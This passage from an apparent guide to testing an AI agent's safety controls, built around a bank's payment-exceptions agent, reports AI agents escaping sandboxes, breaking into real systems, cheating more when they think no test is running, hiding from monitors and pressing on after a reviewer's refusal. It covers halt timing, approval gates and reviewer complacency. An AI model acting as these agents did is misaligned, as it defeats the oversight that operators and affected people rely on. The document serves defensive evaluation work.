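The same incident is a good argument for timing how long a stop control takes to halt an agent, because a test of the alarm alone would have passed. An agent in training had found a gap in its sandbox's network filtering and was sending questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it continued for roughly two and a half hours after the alert, until staff shut it down manually.

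The company later built a central system called Control Room, which can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. 日本時事新聞 attributes the delay to the system that runs the models, which keeps a temporary copy of each job's authorisation. OpenAI is working to make that system detect a withdrawn authorisation sooner. The halt takes effect in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. For research on frontier models, the control also fails closed, meaning that output stops if Control Room becomes unavailable.

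To test its own halt control, the bank would start a long task that includes a background script and a call to another agent. The tester orders the stop and records when the order was given, when the model produced its last output, and when any system the agent can affect last changed. The bank needs to know the time between the order and the last change, which may be longer than the time to the model's last output if scripts are already running. The tester should also repeat the test while the harness is frozen, since that is when somebody may most need the halt to work.

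The control passes if all effects stop within a time limit set beforehand and nothing restarts by itself. The right limit depends on how fast the agent can do damage. If it writes ten case notes a minute, a halt that takes 35 seconds allows about six more, which somebody can correct by hand. If the agent could release payments, six more actions might be far too many.

### Checking that ordinary work still passes

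A gateway that refuses everything would pass all the negative tests so far, but it would make the agent useless, and the people who depend on the agent would soon press for looser settings or find another way to get the work done. The tester therefore runs a set of ordinary payment exceptions with all the controls on, and checks that the agent can read the records, draft a correction, write its notes and, once somebody has approved the change, make it. If the gateway refuses any of these steps, then a rule is too broad, the profile leaves out something the job requires, or the case did not belong in the set.

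Ali and colleagues measured how quickly this cost can rise by varying only τ, the highest risk score at which their prototype would allow a request.

| Highest score allowed (τ) | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 37.7% |
| 60 | 83.0% | 18.6% |
| 75 | 74.6% | 4.7% |
| 90 | 73.7% | 3.6% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the top row as blocking 99.9% of attacks, so a profile that reports how many attacks a control blocked should also give the refusal rate at the same setting. In the AgentDojo replay, the gateway allowed every call needed for 91 of the 97 user tasks. Five of the six exceptions were requests to invite somebody whose email address was on a web page but not in the directory. Ali and colleagues left these errors in their results and did not adjust the rules to suit the benchmark.

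The bank should draw its ordinary test cases from real payment exceptions, including the awkward ones, because testers tend to invent tidy cases. In the deployment that Guda and colleagues describe, applicants needed both a working phone number and a working email address to prove who they were. The team learned from observing real applicants that about one in nine legitimate applicants had only one of these and could not use the automated process. A test set in which every invented customer had both would have missed the problem.

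### Reconstructing a case from its records

All these tests involve staged events. Guda and colleagues add a check that can run on every real case. It depends on five invariants, which they numbered C1 to C5:

- **C1:** Every consequential step in a case carries the same case identifier.
- **C2:** The agent uses only the tools and capabilities permitted for its role and task.
- **C3:** Every decision that depends on a policy uses the version currently in force.
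- **C4:** Only selected fields, with personal information removed, reach the model.
- **C5:** The case identifier alone is enough to recover the full basis of the decision.

The software collects every event recorded under one case identifier. The case fails if there are no events, if the event numbering has a gap, or if data reached the model without evidence that the system had removed personal information. The case is incomplete if the records lack a policy, a tool call or a decision. The software then tests each event against the invariants, for example by comparing the tools used with the permitted list. A case that fails or is incomplete goes to a person, and the automated decision does not take effect.

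Guda and colleagues prove that a case passes exactly when all five invariants hold. Like FORGE's guarantee, the proof assumes complete mediation and correct facts, which here include the lists of permissions and current policies. It also assumes that the log contains all the relevant fields and cannot be rewritten. They regard a tool call outside the controlled path as the main way the guarantee fails in practice, so the check cannot replace the search for routes. Even a case with perfect records can contain a bad decision.

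For the payment-exceptions agent, the tester can pick closed cases at random and ask for a full record of each from its case number: what the agent read, what it proposed, who approved it, and what the system then did. At first, the KYC deployment would have failed this test. It logged its tool calls, but an auditor could not reliably find the calls that belonged to a given case. The team fixed this by requiring the case identifier on every call. That meant changing and retesting every existing tool, so the bank would be better off designing its tools to include the case number from the start.

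Internal auditors found the deployment's most serious fault, which did not involve an attacker. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the agent could not use the new policy until a person signed it off. In the meantime, the agent kept applying the old policy and put customers through a check they no longer needed. The agent's own monitoring did not detect the fault. Verifying only that the policy was approved would probably have missed it too, because the old version was still marked as approved.

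To remedy this, Guda and colleagues propose treating the arrival of a new policy as a warning about the old one, and sending affected cases to a person until somebody has signed off the replacement. Their published software tests for a stale policy, an altered log entry, a tool call outside the controlled path and a crash halfway through a call, each with an expected verdict fixed in advance. The software runs on invented data, and the company's audit records are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the account of the real deployment. But the bank can easily copy the stale-policy test by adding one operation to its list of material actions, then submitting that operation repeatedly under the agent's identity and recording how long the gate keeps letting it through without approval.

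## How much does a clean test result prove?

Suppose the payment-exceptions agent works through 300 test cases and never tries to release a payment. In a separate test, an engineer submits a payment request under the agent's identity and the gateway rejects it. Both results are clean, but the first is evidence about how the agent behaves, while the second is evidence about whether the gateway would block a payment request if the agent made one.

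"The agent cannot release a payment" is a claim about a mechanism, so a single payment that gets through refutes it, however many others the gateway refused. Because fixed software applies the rule, the bank learns very little more from sending the same request 300 times than from sending it once. It learns more from 300 different requests that vary the route, the format and which components are down.

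"The agent rarely tries to release a payment" is a claim about behaviour. The model may handle the same case differently on another run, so one clean run is very weak evidence for the claim, and one attempt to release a payment doesn't refute it. The claim should be backed by a measured rate, with an interval that shows how far the true rate could be from it.

### What 300 clean runs leave open

Let p be the chance that the agent fails in any one run, and assume for now that the runs are independent and alike. The chance of one clean run is 1 − p, so the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers reject any value of p that would produce such a clean streak less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot reject satisfies:

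(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate, with 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1 |

After 300 clean runs, the true failure rate may be zero, or it may be high enough to cause about a hundred failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a year at this volume, the bank would need about 11 million clean runs. Testing therefore cannot establish a floor such as "the agent never attempts to release a payment". The bank can instead require no attempts in a stated number of runs and put the resulting bound in the profile.

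The bank should rely on the mechanism to prevent failures as costly as a wrong payment. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) similarly says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

The bound also depends on whether the tester counts tool calls or whole runs. If one in a thousand tool calls fails, a run of 100 calls has a nearly 10% chance of at least one failure. That figure is rough because, as Richard and colleagues point out, each step's output becomes the next step's input, so errors are not independent.

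A run counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure. If the bank's checks catch half of all failures, 300 apparently clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 2%, rather than 1%. For this reason, UK AISI treats the number of cheating attempts its monitor detects as a lower bound.

### Six bad runs in 141,006

When Anthropic searched its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, it found six runs in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems, out of 141,006. That is one in 23,501. At this rate, a random sample of 300 runs would include a bad one only about 1.3% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the sample would have to be far larger:

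n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 6/141,006) ≈ 70,000

One attempt to open an outside connection in each affected environment could have exposed the fault, because it tests the mechanism directly.

The calculation is only an illustration, because the runs were neither independent nor alike. Four of the six bad runs came from a single exercise, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. All six took place in environments built by the same partner, while the full set of runs covered different exercises and models. The average is too high for a properly sealed environment and probably far too low for a misconfigured one. The count also leaves out the seventh bad run, which Anthropic found later.

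The bank's 300 runs may have a similar problem. If they consist of 30 payment exceptions repeated ten times each, and each exception gives the same result every time, the bank has only 30 independent results, which raises the bound from 1% to 9.5%.

### Variation between runs

Usually the repeats do not all turn out the same way. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Narayanan and colleagues gave each of 15 models every task five times, with deliberate randomness switched off where the model allowed it. They measured consistency with this formula, averaged over the tasks:

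C = (2p̂ − 1)²

Here p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three out of five scores 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. This matters for any rule about the order of actions, such as one against sending a message after reading confidential data. The agents coped fairly well with broken tools, but many were sensitive to a harmless rewording of the request. A bank that tests each case with only one wording could easily miss this sensitivity.

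Rabanser, Narayanan and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) into an overall score. They leave safety out of the score and treat it as a hard constraint, reporting how often agents broke a rule and how serious the violations were. In simulated customer service, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

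These measures are useful for comparing agents, but five runs per task reveal little about rare failures. By the formula for clean runs, five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% on that task. The test set can also contain errors. The researchers used only 26 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. With the faulty tasks included, some agents looked overconfident because errors in the answer key made their correct work count as wrong.

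A single good run can also mislead. In July, Anthropic noted that its newest model was the only one to stop after recognising a real target, which was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that this needed more testing. When Anthropic later replayed parts of that run, the model kept attacking in most of the replays. The company now thinks the good outcome may have been luck.

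### A rate belongs to its setting

Claude Mythos 5 accounted for one of the six bad runs in Anthropic's search, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) when internet access was deliberately left open. Even if those runs were independent, the true rate in that setting could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. In Anthropic's simulation of its own incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

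The settings differed in what the model could reach and in whether the task had a legitimate solution, and the researchers counted different things, so none of these figures is the model's true rate of bad behaviour. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the exercise's scope. The real runs also involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a short test might have ended before the bad behaviour started.

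A rate can also depend heavily on its denominator. In a simulated sandbox test by the UK AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. But the model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. A bank assessing its containment needs the 45%, because the next model may refuse less often. The 16% is a better guide to how often this model would escape if the bank gave it the same instructions.

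An average is less useful when attackers choose the inputs. For example, 0.2% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against FORGE. If an attacker tried 1,000 different attacks and each independently had that chance of success, at least one would succeed about 86% of the time, and the attacker could then reuse it. Real attempts would not be independent, and a new kind of attack might do much better than anything in the benchmark. Rabanser, Narayanan and colleagues did not test attacks, so even a perfect reliability score from their method would not measure this risk.

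### Models that suspect a test

A test that closely resembles production can still give a misleading rate if the model detects the difference. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

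A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic has tried to measure how often the suspicion matters by having an investigator examine the model's internal activity and a judge score whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to system card results quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct a measured failure rate for the effect of awareness.

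A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the change by giving models an easy opportunity to cheat, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% and 53%. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with added safeguards. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment. Still, if a bank measured a 7% cheating rate in an obvious test, the agent could cheat about five times as often when nothing mentions a test.

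Models can also behave worse when they suspect that their environment is simulated. In the simulated version of Anthropic's incident, two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions about 30% of the time, always after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for real systems.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give a good reason not to dismiss such results on the grounds that the model knew nobody would get hurt. In simulated versions of the UK institute's incident, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

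Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated scenarios as research assistants at an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. They found no confirmed cases, but some of the models could tell evaluation from deployment. The result is therefore somewhat less reassuring about real research work than about the simulated scenarios.

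The bank can run the same cases with and without an obvious sign of testing, and report both rates. Once the agent is live, the gateway's log of refused requests shows how often the agent attempts forbidden actions in real work through the routes the gateway covers. The direct test of the gateway doesn't have this problem, because the gateway applies its rule whether or not the model suspects it is being tested.

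### What a formal proof adds

Tests cover a finite number of requests, while a proof can cover every request that fits its assumptions. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a system that authorises an agent's tool calls using code written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The deployed monitor runs the same functions that the proofs cover.

In their main example, an agent may send the public fields of a private report to Alice, once. The agent chooses the calls, but before a message goes out the monitor checks:

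- that the content's label is "Public" and that it came from the tool that strips out private fields;
- that the recipient matches the address returned by a designated directory lookup;
- that both the user's permissions and a separate limit set by the application still allow a send.

The monitor deducts the send from both allowances before it calls the mail tool. If the tool then fails, the agent has still used its one attempt, so it can't send twice when the first outcome is unclear.

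The main proofs concern changes to permissions, whose effects are easy to misjudge. Suppose an agent may delete A and B once each, and the monitor checks the permission for B before the one for A. Somebody then widens the first permission to cover either. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, so a legitimate task fails. It can also delete A a second time, which was forbidden before the change.

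Shivakumar and colleagues prove that certain kinds of change keep every previously permitted sequence of calls working, regardless of its length or the data in the calls. Of 51 test changes they wrote themselves, their checks certified all 21 that preserved the existing tasks and none of the 30 that did not. The guarantee does not cover safety. Raising Alice's limit from one message to two preserves every existing task but permits a second message, which the original rule forbade.

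Like FORGE's guarantee, these proofs hold only under certain assumptions, most of which the bank could test on its own system.

| What the proof takes for granted | How it could fail at the bank | A check |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor handles one call at a time | Two calls arrive together and both use the same approval | Submit both at once |
| Tools do only what they declare | Saving a case note also emails the customer | Trace each tool's effects |
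| Every relevant action passes the monitor | A script opens its own connection | Try each route |
| The Python software around the Lean code is correct | It loads a different rule from the one the bank wrote | Send forbidden calls to the running system |
| Reviewers judge correctly | Somebody approves a wrong change | Include known errors among the requests for approval |

The policy also has to state the right rule. An early version of the Alice policy checked the label and the address but not where the content came from, so the agent could send her unrelated public text. Requiring the content to come from the stripping tool closed that gap, but the agent could still send an attacker's document if it ran the document through the tool first. Another rule about the document's source blocked this and still allowed all six legitimate ways of doing the task. The monitor had enforced each version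 correctly. Similarly, a proof that nobody can bypass the bank's approval gate would not cover an operation that the bank forgot to list as material.

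## When does human approval count as a control?

Suppose the payment-exceptions agent decides that a payment failed because the customer misspelled the payee's name, and proposes to record this in the case file. The bank's fixed rules permit such proposals, so they will not catch a wrong explanation. The person at the approval gate has to check the explanation against the evidence before a colleague relies on it.

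Many profiles depend on approval because it covers judgements that nobody has managed to turn into rules. Hsu and colleagues rely on it in both of their fully worked examples. A person approves each merge of the coding agent's work, and an analyst approves the outcome of each financial-crime alert. Developers rely on it too. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents and found that 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, while 53% restricted what the agent could access.

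Testing the gate can show that no change goes through without a click, but not that the person clicking would refuse a wrong one. Let w be the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong, and c the share of those that reviewers catch. The share of all proposals that are wrong and take effect anyway is:

w(1 − c)

If reviewers approve everything, c is zero and the gate only delays the agent's mistakes.

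### When approving becomes a reflex

Under the scheme by Hsu and colleagues, a deployment where people approve requests reflexively counts as T3, not T2. To support a T2 claim, the approval log has to show that people take time over requests and sometimes edit or reject them.

The new label, T3, may not fit either. A T3 agent has to recognise when it needs a person, and an agent designed on the assumption that somebody would check everything may be unable to. The bank would have to run the T3 tests before claiming that tier.

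Evidence about approvals has to come from the live deployment, even when an independent assessor runs all the other tests. Reviewers may be more careful in a staged exercise than at the end of a normal working day. Many teams could not supply this evidence today, since only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey reported logging or auditing their agents' actions.

### What an approval log can show

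A reviewer who approves a two-page change in one second has not read it, but a long delay is much weaker evidence that the reviewer did. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects on GitHub. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours in each person's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in the later ones. The reviewers also wrote fewer comments in the later reviews, so the code had probably just spent longer in a queue. The bank should therefore measure review time from when the reviewer opens a request.

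Edits and rejections are better signs that the reviewer is thinking, although their frequency also depends on how good the agent is. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of prompts that ask permission for a single action, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Some of those rejections will reflect taste rather than errors, but users do object when the agent gives them something they can judge.

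Human approval often does not count as a control. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Hsu and colleagues want the log to show that reviewers saw the affected resource and the consequence. At the bank, "Update case 4417?" would not meet this requirement. A better request would show the old and new text side by side, name the payment concerned, and warn that the payments team will act on the record.

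Wu and colleagues found some support for this in a survey. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands, access to secrets and two other kinds of sensitive action without close review. The survey cannot show whether reading diffs made developers more careful or whether careful developers were more likely to read them.

### Seeding the queue with errors

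A more direct test is to put wrong proposals in front of reviewers and count how many they catch. At the bank, it might work like this:

1. A tester writes proposals that look like the agent's but contain a material error, such as an explanation that the payment record contradicts.
2. The harness mixes them into the ordinary queue, with a mark that reviewers cannot see.
3. If a reviewer approves one, the enforcement point blocks it anyway, so the error never reaches a case file.
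4. The tester records the decision and tells the reviewer afterwards.

Suppose reviewers catch 14 of 20 seeded errors. The observed catch rate p̂ is 70%, but 20 is a small number. A standard way to calculate the range of plausible true rates is the Wilson interval:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of seeded errors and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result runs from about 48% to 85%.

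People who clicked through everything would have caught none of the errors, so the result is good evidence that at least some review is real. If the times, edits and rejections in the log agree, the bank can reasonably keep its T2 claim. But the result is also compatible with reviewers missing half of all wrong proposals, so it does not show that approval reliably stops them. If the bank had set a minimum catch rate of 80% before the test, it could not say that the reviewers had met it. Catching all 20 errors would have been enough, because the interval would then have run from 84% to 100%.

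More seeded errors would narrow the range. With 140 caught out of 200, it would run from 63% to 76%. The formula also assumes that the results are independent, which they won't be if one person accounts for most of the misses. If five reviewers each received four seeded errors and one of them approved all four, the average would not show that this person's share of the work has no effective approval.

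### Why people stop checking

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) draws on earlier research about industrial plants and aircraft to argue that automation leaves people with tasks they do badly. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer effectively monitor a display on which little happens. Making operators keep a log does not guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. They can also click an approval button without noticing what they are approving.

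Automation complacency is the habit of checking a machine too little because it is usually right. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested for it in 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis, which the students could check against the raw data before accepting. They had trained for hours, and the researchers had warned them that the aid was imperfect and that they should always check its diagnoses.

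After five or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail (20%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 (4.5%) who had seen it fail at the start of the session. The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference, but so few students accepted the wrong diagnosis that the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

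Five of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened all the data they needed to reject it. Most of these five apparently looked at the figures without taking them in. A log of the documents each reviewer opened would therefore have made these five look thorough. Checking time would not have helped much either, because among the students who worked with the aid longest, those who had seen it fail checked more data but did not take significantly longer.

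Reichenbach and colleagues also summarise experiments from 2008 that used the same kind of simulation, in which between 20% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Operators who had experienced failures in training were less complacent afterwards. Experiencing failure seems to work better than a warning. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that experts are susceptible too, and that neither training nor instructions prevent people from following bad automated advice. Training and instructions may still reduce how often this happens.

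### How people approve agents' requests

The best recent test of reviewers comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

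The large sample makes the 95% interval narrow, about 12% to 16%, but the interval accounts only for chance variation. The testers were not working on their own code and had little at stake, so developers might do better on real projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It used the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

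The students caught far more errors than the testers did. The experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but it probably matters a lot that checking the aid was central to the students' job, whereas a permission prompt interrupts people who are trying to do something else. The bank's reviewers are more likely to resemble the students if approving changes is their assigned work, with time set aside for it.

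Approval habits also change with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures from ordinary use of Claude Code, which can be compared with the results on testers and GitHub reviewers.

| Measure | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Testers who refused the dangerous command (Anthropic) | About 17% early in a session | About 5% after 50 or more prompts |
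| Claude Code sessions with everything approved automatically (The Decoder) | About 20% for new users | Over 40% after about 750 sessions |
| Work steps that users interrupted (The Decoder) | About 5% | About 9% |
| Reviews that approved an agent's code (Yu and colleagues) | 27.9% in the first tenth of a person's reviews | 42.4% in the last tenth |
| Comments on specific lines, per review (Yu and colleagues) | 1.01 | 0.79 |

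The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users switch from approving each step to intervening when something looks wrong, rather than simply losing interest. That may be a sensible way to work, but a profile that describes it as T2 is false. The GitHub reviewers still approved fewer than half of the submissions at the end, so they were not simply approving everything.

Knowing the risks may not make people review an agent's actions more carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, against 43% among those who did not, and differences in how much they used agents did not explain the gap. Developers of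 safety-critical systems also reported more frequent approval without close review for six of the seven kinds of action. These results are self-reported and the sample does not represent all developers, but they give a bank no reason to assume that high-stakes work or a risk briefing will produce careful approvals.

### A good agent or a careless reviewer?

A reviewer who approves 97% of requests may be working with a very good agent. If reviewers never reject a correct proposal, the rejection rate r is:

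r = wc

A 3% rejection rate could mean that 3% of proposals are wrong and reviewers catch them all, or that 22% are wrong and reviewers catch 14% of them. There is no way to tell which from the log alone, but a seeded test gives a separate estimate of c, the share of errors that reviewers catch. If the bank's reviewers reject 3% of proposals and catch 70% of errors, about 4.3% of proposals are wrong, and roughly 13 in every 1,000 are wrong and get through. Given the interval from the test of 20 errors, between about 5 and 32 in every 1,000 could be wrong and get through.

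Yu and colleagues face the same ambiguity. They think habit explains their results better than justified trust, because reviewers commented less as they approved more. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. Approval rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the calendar date, which counts against the idea that the agents simply improved. For any one reviewer, though, experience and time increase together, and Yu and colleagues concede that they had no direct measure of code quality.

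Seeded errors may not resemble real ones. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, let some of their 24 participants experience an alarm system that missed faults. These participants later relied less on the alarm, but they checked the system's diagnoses no more carefully. How well reviewers catch one kind of error may therefore be weak evidence of how well they catch another. The bank should base its seeded errors on mistakes the agent has made, include several kinds, and report the results for each kind separately. Hsu and colleagues list as an open question whether such tests predict how people handle unusual cases in real work.

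Seeded errors also have to be rare. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. If one request in 200 is a seeded error and each reviewer handles 50 requests a day, a team of five needs 16 working days to review 20 seeded errors. Even at that rate, reviewers who have recently missed an error will probably check more carefully, so the measured catch rate may apply only while the seeding continues.

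A log detailed enough to reveal careless approval can also be used to monitor staff. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. Punitive use could also make the log worse as evidence, because reviewers who expect punishment for quick approvals can leave the window open for a minute before clicking, and those who expect it for missed errors can reject anything unusual. The bank could report results by team and use individual results only for training and to distribute work.

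Nobody has validated a threshold for any of these measures. Hsu and colleagues say that field studies must establish how approval times, edit rates and catch rates correspond to tiers, and that the minimum may differ between domains. Until then, the bank should choose its own minimum before testing and publish the measured rate, the number of seeded errors and the interval with the tier.

### Approving every action or only the irreversible ones

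Asking less often should leave people with more attention for each request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several ways to do this. A user can approve a whole plan, grant permission for an entire session, or run the agent in a sandbox where actions need no approval. Session-wide permission is convenient because it removes most of the checking. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut prompts by 84%, but it is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

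For most deployments, it makes sense to reserve approval for actions that nobody can undo, and to let software limit and reverse the rest. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests stronger warnings or extra confirmation for irreversible actions. Each remaining request also has to show its consequence and reach someone with time to check it, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

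Somebody has to identify the irreversible actions correctly, which is harder than it sounds. A wrong entry in the bank's case file is easy to correct until the payments team acts on it. The bank should therefore require approval before that team can see the entry, not just before the payment. It can let the agent save working notes without approval, provided nobody else relies on them.

T2 requires approval of every material action, so an agent that asks for approval only before irreversible ones is normally T3. A team could keep the T2 label by redefining "material" to mean "irreversible", unless the profile already lists the material operations. An accurate T3 profile is more useful than a T2 profile that relies on someone approving hundreds of actions without reviewing them carefully.

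An automated check can handle many of the requests that people no longer see. Anthropic's check does this and returns some decisions to the user, although the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. An automated check may well stop more dangerous actions than a tired reviewer would, but the bank cannot count it as a person's approval.

A refusal must also have a lasting effect. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the person could not tell whether it was still respecting the intended limit. If a reviewer at the bank rejects an explanation for a failed payment, the harness should hold any later change to that case until the reviewer has looked at it again.

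### Handing the work to a person

At T3, the main risk moves from the approval to the handoff, when the agent stops and a person takes over. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automated system has had no such preparation.

Hsu and colleagues propose measuring the handoff directly. The bank could stage one by giving the agent an exception that turns out, halfway through, to involve possible sanctions evasion. The tester would record:

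- whether the agent asked for help at the right point, and whether it also asks when it has no need to;
- how long a person took to acknowledge the request, and how much longer to take competent control;
- whether the person received the evidence and a record of what the agent had already done;
- whether the half-finished work was still intact;
- what the agent did while it waited.

Acknowledging a request is much easier than taking control. OpenAI's staff acknowledged the September alert promptly, for example, but long before the run stopped.

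The person also has to know how to do the job. Bainbridge observed that skills deteriorate without use, and that the first generation of people to supervise an automated system rely on skills from their earlier manual work. She suggested letting operators take manual control for a short period in each shift. The bank could similarly have its reviewers resolve a few payment exceptions themselves every week, without seeing the agent's answer first.

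## When does a tested profile stop being true?

Suppose the bank finishes testing its payment-exceptions agent on a Friday. Every forbidden request failed, the reviewers caught enough of the seeded errors, and the owner signed the profile. Over the weekend, an administrator gives a staff group the right to alter payments. The agent's service account belongs to that group, so by Monday the agent can alter payments too. Nobody decided to change its risk class, and the profile has not been updated.

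A test describes one configuration at one time. If the bank adds a tool on purpose, its change process can trigger a retest. Other changes can happen without anyone thinking about the agent:

- The vendor replaces the model, perhaps under the same product name.
- The team that runs the case database changes what saving a note does, so the same tool call now also closes the case.
- A credential gains rights through a group or role.
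- The agent's memory fills up with its own earlier conclusions, some of them wrong.
- Somebody edits a procedure that the agent looks up as it works, or replaces it while the agent keeps using the old one.
- An agent that it exchanges messages with gets a new tool.

### Tying a profile to one deployment

Hsu and colleagues tie each profile to a record that lists the deployment's parts, including the exact model version, and when that configuration was in force. If the agent can call other agents, the record also covers what they may do on its behalf. The profile holds until a fixed period ends or a change on its invalidation list occurs, whichever comes first. The period is one month in both fully worked examples.

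The payment-exceptions agent's credential refers to its profile, so the payment system can check which deployment is calling. Model updates are on the invalidation list, so if the vendor releases one, the bank suspends the profile until it has retested the agent. The bank's governance committee can see the suspension the same day.

This works only if the bank detects the change. At the start of each session, software can compare the live access rights, tool list and version numbers with those recorded at the time of the test. This comparison will miss a remote tool that behaves differently under an unchanged version number. Including the agent's memory in the comparison would void the profile daily, because memory changes with every case. The bank could instead clear the memory between cases, or run its tests with a memory as full as those in live use.

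The expiry date covers changes that nobody detected. Hsu and colleagues also mention a stricter option, in which a profile lapses after a few days unless somebody reasserts or revalidates it using fresh information. An owner can reassert a claim without checking it carefully, so renewal should require at least a new reading of the live permissions.

### Which changes matter?

Hsu and colleagues list changes that would normally void a profile: a new domain, a more consequential class of action, the loss of a critical control, a new owner, new delegation paths, and a model or harness change that can alter tested behaviour. They leave open which other changes need a full evaluation and which need only limited retesting. The table applies their list to the bank's agent and adds plausible judgements about smaller changes.

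| Change | Effect on the profile | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The credential gains the right to alter payments | Void | The claim of read-only access is false |
| One kind of material action now skips approval | Void | T2 requires approval of every material action |
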